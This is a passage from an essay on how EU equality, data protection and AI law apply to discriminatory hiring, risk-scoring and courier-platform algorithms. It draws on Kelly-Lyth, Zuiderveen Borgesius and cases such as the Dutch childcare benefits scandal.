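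Kelly-Lyth answers with the example of a model that has learned to prefer applicants who speak slowly, use active verbs and play certain sports. The people it scores highly later receive good appraisals and quick promotions. But if the managers who appraise and promote them favour men, the model has learned to predict that preference. She suggests that a court could refuse to accept preserving an unequal workplace as a legitimate aim, or could require the employer to explain why slow speech matters for the job. She accepts that existing case law may be closer to Hacker's view. But *Kalliri* gives her second suggestion some support, because the CJEU asked there whether height was necessarily connected with the ability to do police work.

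Accuracy is a much better defence if the model predicts an outcome that matters for the job and that biased managers did not decide, such as how many parcels a warehouse worker sorts correctly. Even then, the test data must resemble the people and conditions for which the model will be used. Under *Nobel Plastiques*, the employer would also have to make reasonable accommodation for a disabled worker before relying on her output.

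Accuracy is no defence to direct discrimination. Kelly-Lyth thinks that a model discriminates directly if it gives a lower score for attending a girls' school than for attending a boys' school. She, Jeremias Adams-Prassl and Reuben Binns have also argued that a model that learns from biased decisions to favour men has the equivalent of a manager's unconscious bias, and that this should count as direct discrimination too. The CJEU has not said how closely a factor must overlap with a protected ground to be "inextricably linked" to it, so it is unclear whether a factor shared by 90% of women and 10% of men would qualify.

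### Is it enough to be less biased than a manager?

An employer may argue that its software, though imperfect, is fairer than the people it replaced. Kelly-Lyth imagines two firms whose managers give women worse appraisals. Firm A replaces the appraisals with a scoring tool that still gives women lower scores on average but is less biased than the managers. Firm B keeps its managers' appraisals because it has read about biased algorithms.

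If the tool is appropriate and is the least biased option available, Firm A can probably justify it. Firm B may have a weaker defence, because it knew about the bias, rejected a less harmful method and did nothing else. This does not necessarily oblige employers to automate, because, as Kelly-Lyth points out, Firm B could instead have trained its managers or given their appraisals less weight in promotion decisions. The same options weaken Firm A's defence. The necessity test covers all reasonable alternatives, so Firm A cannot rely only on showing that its tool is better than the worst one. It must also keep looking for better tools, because a practice that was once justified can cease to be when a less biased alternative appears.

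### How the Dutch tax administration could have avoided using nationality

The Dutch government resigned in January 2021 over a scandal in which the tax administration had falsely accused parents of childcare benefit fraud. A model that scored applications for risk had used Dutch nationality as a factor. The Dutch Data Protection Authority found that applicants without Dutch nationality could receive higher risk scores, which made officials more likely to examine their applications by hand. The authority considered this extra scrutiny a particular disadvantage.

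Nationality is not one of the grounds in the equality directives, so the authority relied on Article 21 of the Charter and on the requirement of fairness in data protection law. According to Weerts and colleagues, the authority analysed the case as indirect discrimination, although the model's explicit use of nationality looks like direct discrimination. It also identified a less harmful factor. Nationality alone did not determine eligibility for the benefit, because lawful residence mattered too. The model could instead have checked whether an applicant was Dutch, an EU citizen registered in a Dutch municipality, or a citizen of another country with a valid residence permit.

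A Turkish mother with a valid permit could receive a higher risk score than a Dutch mother under the original factor, but both would satisfy the condition under the alternative. The tax administration could hardly object that the alternative was less effective, because it was closer to the legal requirement the model was supposed to help enforce. A strength test has the same advantage over a height limit. The alternative would still have some unequal effects, because only foreign nationals can lose out through a late permit renewal or a mistake in the register. It also would not have corrected how officials treated the parents whom the model flagged.

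Kelly-Lyth reads *CHEZ* as requiring an employer to use a less biased system if it is equally accurate and reasonably available, and thinks employers should arguably also make reasonable efforts to reduce bias in the system they have. The choice is usually harder because the less biased system appears to work slightly less well. An employer may object that it is three percentage points less accurate. But in the hiring example above, the model with the lower accuracy figure found all the able women. A court should therefore ask what the accuracy figure measures before accepting the difference as a loss to the business.

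### What accommodation could require of software

If the law requires accommodation, it could affect several parts of an automated system.

| Change | Example | Possible difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| A different target | A delivery platform rewards the share of available peak slots a courier works, instead of the number | Nobody may want the slots on a popular rest day |
| A different input | A benefits agency checks lawful residence instead of nationality | The new input may also disadvantage a protected group |
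| A recorded reason for absence | A booking score ignores shifts that a courier missed because of a disability | Couriers must disclose private information |
| Another route | An applicant with a stammer speaks to a recruiter instead of taking an automated video interview | The recruiter may take longer or use a different standard |
| Human review with power to grant exceptions | A manager restores a courier's booking priority after medical treatment lowered his score | The manager may simply defer to the score |

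For a disabled worker, Article 5 can require any of these changes unless they would place a disproportionate burden on the employer. The US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, whose guidance Kelly-Lyth cites, suggests giving applicants extra time or a version of a test that works with a screen reader. It also warns that software may predict how an applicant would perform in typical working conditions, although she might do much better in a quieter room. That prediction is of little use to an employer that would have to provide the quieter room.

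Under EU law, an employer generally has to make reasonable accommodation only once it knows about a particular person's disability. By then it may already have bought software that cannot work with a screen reader. The UN Special Rapporteur on the rights of persons with disabilities has suggested that employers should sometimes plan ahead. Kelly-Lyth adds that using an inaccessible tool could itself be indirect discrimination if an accessible tool that worked equally well was reasonably available. That gives employers a reason to ask about accessibility before they buy.

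For religion, sex and the other grounds, a worker must rely on the necessity test, which is usually easier for an employer to pass. The first two changes in the table are the most useful here, because they can remove a disadvantage for everyone without individuals having to explain themselves. The other three help people whose situation the developers did not foresee.

Human review helps only if the reviewer can do something that the software cannot. Zuiderveen Borgesius notes that people may follow a computer's recommendation because it seems rational or because doing so reduces their responsibility. A manager who sees only a courier's low score has no reason to depart from it. He needs to know why the courier missed his shifts and have the authority to restore the courier's priority.

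### May a model use a protected characteristic?

To check whether a model disadvantages women, a developer needs to know which applicants are women. Using applicants' sex to compare the results treats nobody less favourably, so it should not be direct discrimination. This is less clear if the developer uses sex to train the model. Weerts and colleagues describe a technique called "massaging", which changes some of the recorded outcomes in the training data, for example from "not hired" to "hired". It alters cases near the cut-off, on the assumption that discrimination is most likely there. The finished model may not use an applicant's sex as an input. In that case, a rejected man cannot say that it would have accepted a woman with the same CV, although he might object that the developer adjusted the data in women's favour.

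Separate cut-offs are the riskiest option. If a model accepts women with a score of 65 but men only with 70, a man with 67 is rejected. He would have been accepted as a woman, as would a man of 1.67 m under the old Greek height limits. The employer would probably have to defend this as positive action, which EU law allows only within strict limits. A fixed five-point advantage leaves no room for the individual assessment that the CJEU required in *Marschall*. The advantage would be easier to defend if it affected only who receives training.

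The best argument for separate cut-offs is that the score may be wrong. If the test underestimates women by five points, a woman with 65 and a man with 70 are equally able, and two cut-offs treat them alike. But an employer with good evidence of such an error can often correct it without considering anyone's sex, by finding the questions that cause it and removing them. In *Test-Achats*, the CJEU struck down insurers' use of sex to assess risks and calculate premiums. An employer should therefore not assume that accurate statistics about men and women entitle it to treat individuals differently by sex.

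Disability is different because Article 5 requires employers to provide reasonable accommodation for it. Giving a blind applicant more time is one example, and a sighted applicant could not complain that he received less.

### What the AI Act adds, and when

The EU's AI Act of 2024 distinguishes providers, which develop AI systems or have them developed and put them on the market, from deployers, which use them. Apart from its bans, its strictest requirements apply to "high-risk" systems. These include systems used in employment, and Kelly-Lyth notes that the original proposal already classed software for managing workers as high-risk. The European Commission's *Article 10*, an online guide to the Act's rule on data, says the rule requires high-quality datasets that are relevant, representative and free of errors. Providers must also look for biases that are likely to lead to discrimination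 prohibited by EU law, and take steps to prevent and correct them.

These requirements do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted in July, postponed them from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for systems in listed fields such as employment. For AI that forms part of certain regulated products, the date is now 2 August 2028. One reason for the delay was a lack of technical standards. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, reports that the standards bodies had published only one by then, on quality management.

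Providers of older systems have even more time. If a provider has lawfully put a high-risk system on the market before the relevant date, the requirements apply only once the system's design changes significantly. A company that launches a hiring tool in November 2027 could therefore keep selling it unchanged to private employers for years. Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, even if the design has not changed.

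Even a provider that follows the rule on data may miss the problem with the delivery platform's target. Its shift records could be complete, representative and free of errors, and still show that couriers with a weekly rest day work fewer peak slots. Whether the platform must "correct" that difference depends on whether it amounts to prohibited discrimination under the equality directives.

### Sensitive data and platform work

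Testing a system for bias can conflict with data protection. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) generally prohibits using data about a person's ethnic origin, religion, health or sexual orientation unless an exception applies. Sex and age are not on this list, so checking a system's effects on women or older workers is easier. Since the summer of 2026, Article 4a of the AI Act has allowed providers of high-risk systems to use such restricted data where this is strictly necessary to find and correct bias. The amendment that added this article also extended the permission, on similar conditions, to deployers and to providers of other AI systems.

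An organisation may process sensitive data to correct bias only if other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would be inadequate. It must secure the sensitive data, keep it from other parties, and delete it once the bias is corrected or the retention period ends, whichever comes first. The National Law Review reports that two EU data protection bodies recommended in January 2026 that such processing remain strictly necessary and subject to robust safeguards.

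Article 4a expressly places no obligation to look for bias on deployers or on providers of systems that are not high-risk. It is also better suited to correcting a system once than to maintaining a permanent exception. A platform could use data on couriers' religion to discover that its score disadvantages those who observe a rest day. But the duty to delete the data would be an obstacle to keeping each courier's religion on file and adjusting his score every week. The platform could avoid needing such a file by letting every courier choose, without giving a reason, one day a week that does not count towards the score.

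The GDPR also requires an impact assessment for high-risk uses of personal data, and it gives people some protection against significant decisions that software makes alone. If an employer is allowed to make such decisions because they are necessary for a contract, it must let the person obtain human intervention and contest the result. Kelly-Lyth notes that this protection does not apply when a manager treats the software's score as one factor among several, as is common in employment.

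The Platform Work Directive, adopted in 2024, is more specific about couriers and others who work through digital platforms. Member States had until 2 December 2026 to implement it. Platforms must explain the main parameters of their automated systems. At least every two years, they must also evaluate how the systems' decisions affect people, including their equal treatment at work. If an evaluation reveals a high risk of discrimination, the platform must take the necessary steps, which may include changing or abandoning the system. A human must make any decision to suspend or close a worker's account, and workers can ask for a review.

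These rules would have made it easier to challenge scores like those in the Italian courier cases. But they do not require a system to reach a particular value of a fairness measure, and neither does the AI Act or the GDPR. None of them gives a courier a general right to a score that allows for his rest day, or obliges an employer to publish how its software treats each protected group.

### How can anyone prove that an opaque system discriminates?

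A claimant can challenge a model's decision without understanding how the model works. For indirect discrimination, she needs only evidence of its effect on people like her. For direct discrimination, Kelly-Lyth suggests a simulation. An expert could enter the same application twice, changing only "girls' school" to "boys' school", and compare the scores. Because an expert cannot run this test on a human manager, discrimination can be easier to prove when software makes the decision.

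Once the burden of proof has shifted, an employer that cannot explain why its model scores certain applicants higher will struggle to show that this scoring is necessary. It also cannot easily prove that a lower score had nothing to do with sex.

Evidence that an automated system discriminates can be hard for claimants to obtain. Zuiderveen Borgesius gives the example of a bank whose website automatically refuses a customer a loan. The customer does not learn the reason and cannot see whether the bank refuses more women than men. The bank may not know either. EU equality law gives claimants no general right to the defendant's data, although the CJEU held in *Meister* (2012) that a court may take into account an employer's refusal to provide information. During the childcare benefits scandal, parents who asked for their files received pages of blacked-out text. Weerts and colleagues think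 that such secrecy can help shift the burden of proof, but this benefits only people who already suspect discrimination.

Rights of access under the GDPR do not fill this gap, because they let a person see her own data but not other applicants' results. The AI Act's right to an explanation of certain decisions based on high-risk systems has the same limitation. Equality bodies are in a better position because, under the European Union's 2026 amendments, public bodies that enforce non-discrimination law can obtain documents about a system through the authority that supervises the AI market, if they need them for their work. An equality body with enough staff and expertise could therefore find a pattern that no single applicant would notice.

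### Is the employer or the supplier liable?

Kelly-Lyth argues that employers should normally be liable when their software discriminates, whether they developed, bought or licensed it. An employer that used a publisher's written test would have to justify the test's effects, and the same applies to licensed software. The directives support this view because they state that there "shall be no direct or indirect discrimination" in employment, without requiring a human wrongdoer. Australian law, by contrast, prohibits direct discrimination by a "person", which may leave a gap when software decides alone.

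The scholar Ljupcho Grozdanovski has proposed that defendants should be able to rely on the absence of human agency. That would protect a small firm that could not have discovered a fault in its supplier's model, but it would also reward employers for leaving decisions to software and asking few questions. Kelly-Lyth's approach gives employers a reason to demand test results from the supplier and a contract that makes the supplier share the cost of a successful claim. Her approach can be harsh on an employer that did everything it reasonably could, but the CJEU accepted a similar result in *Cresco*, where private employers had to pay for a discriminatory law they had obeyed.

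The EU directives do not specify who is liable, so national law may also allow a claim against the supplier. The AI Act will eventually give suppliers their own duties, but public authorities enforce these, and fining a supplier does not reverse a job applicant's rejection.

### Does Europe need new rules?

Kelly-Lyth considers existing equality law "remarkably robust". In her view, most of the difficulties scholars attribute to algorithms are old ones, such as where to draw the line between direct and indirect discrimination. She would keep the current definitions and improve enforcement, above all by making employers publish impact assessments in a standard format. With Anna Thomas, she has proposed that employers consult the people affected and publish the assessments with confidential parts removed.

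Zuiderveen Borgesius agrees that the ban on indirect discrimination covers many harmful systems, but he sees severe weaknesses in the law. Discrimination may stay hidden, and the justification test is so open-ended that companies cannot tell in advance what it allows. He would add rules for particular sectors. In *Equality, artificial intelligence, algorithms and automated decisions* (2026), a presentation for lawyers, he prioritises strict enforcement of existing law in the short term and says new rules may be needed later.

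His example in that presentation is the Princeton Review, an American company that charged between $6,600 and $8,400 for the same online course, depending on the customer's postcode. The news organisation ProPublica found that Asian customers were almost twice as likely as others to be offered a higher price. Zuiderveen Borgesius thinks a judge would probably accept profit as a legitimate aim, but whether the pricing was proportionate would depend on factors such as the type of product and the size of the price difference. A sector-specific rule could settle the matter by forbidding price differences based on postcodes for such courses.

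The two scholars are closer than their labels suggest, since both want better enforcement and both recognise that victims often cannot see the discrimination. They differ mainly over the open-ended justification test. There is a good case for keeping the test, because it lets a court examine a model's target, inputs and alternatives, which a fixed rule might overlook. But it gives little guidance to a developer deciding whether to pay for a second way of assessing people. A rule for recruitment software could require a second way for people whom the system cannot assess, and leave the rest to the general test.

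Kelly-Lyth is right that many gaps in the law are older than algorithms, but that is no reason to leave them open. A deaf woman who can prove why a bank's software refused her a loan still has no claim under the equality directives.
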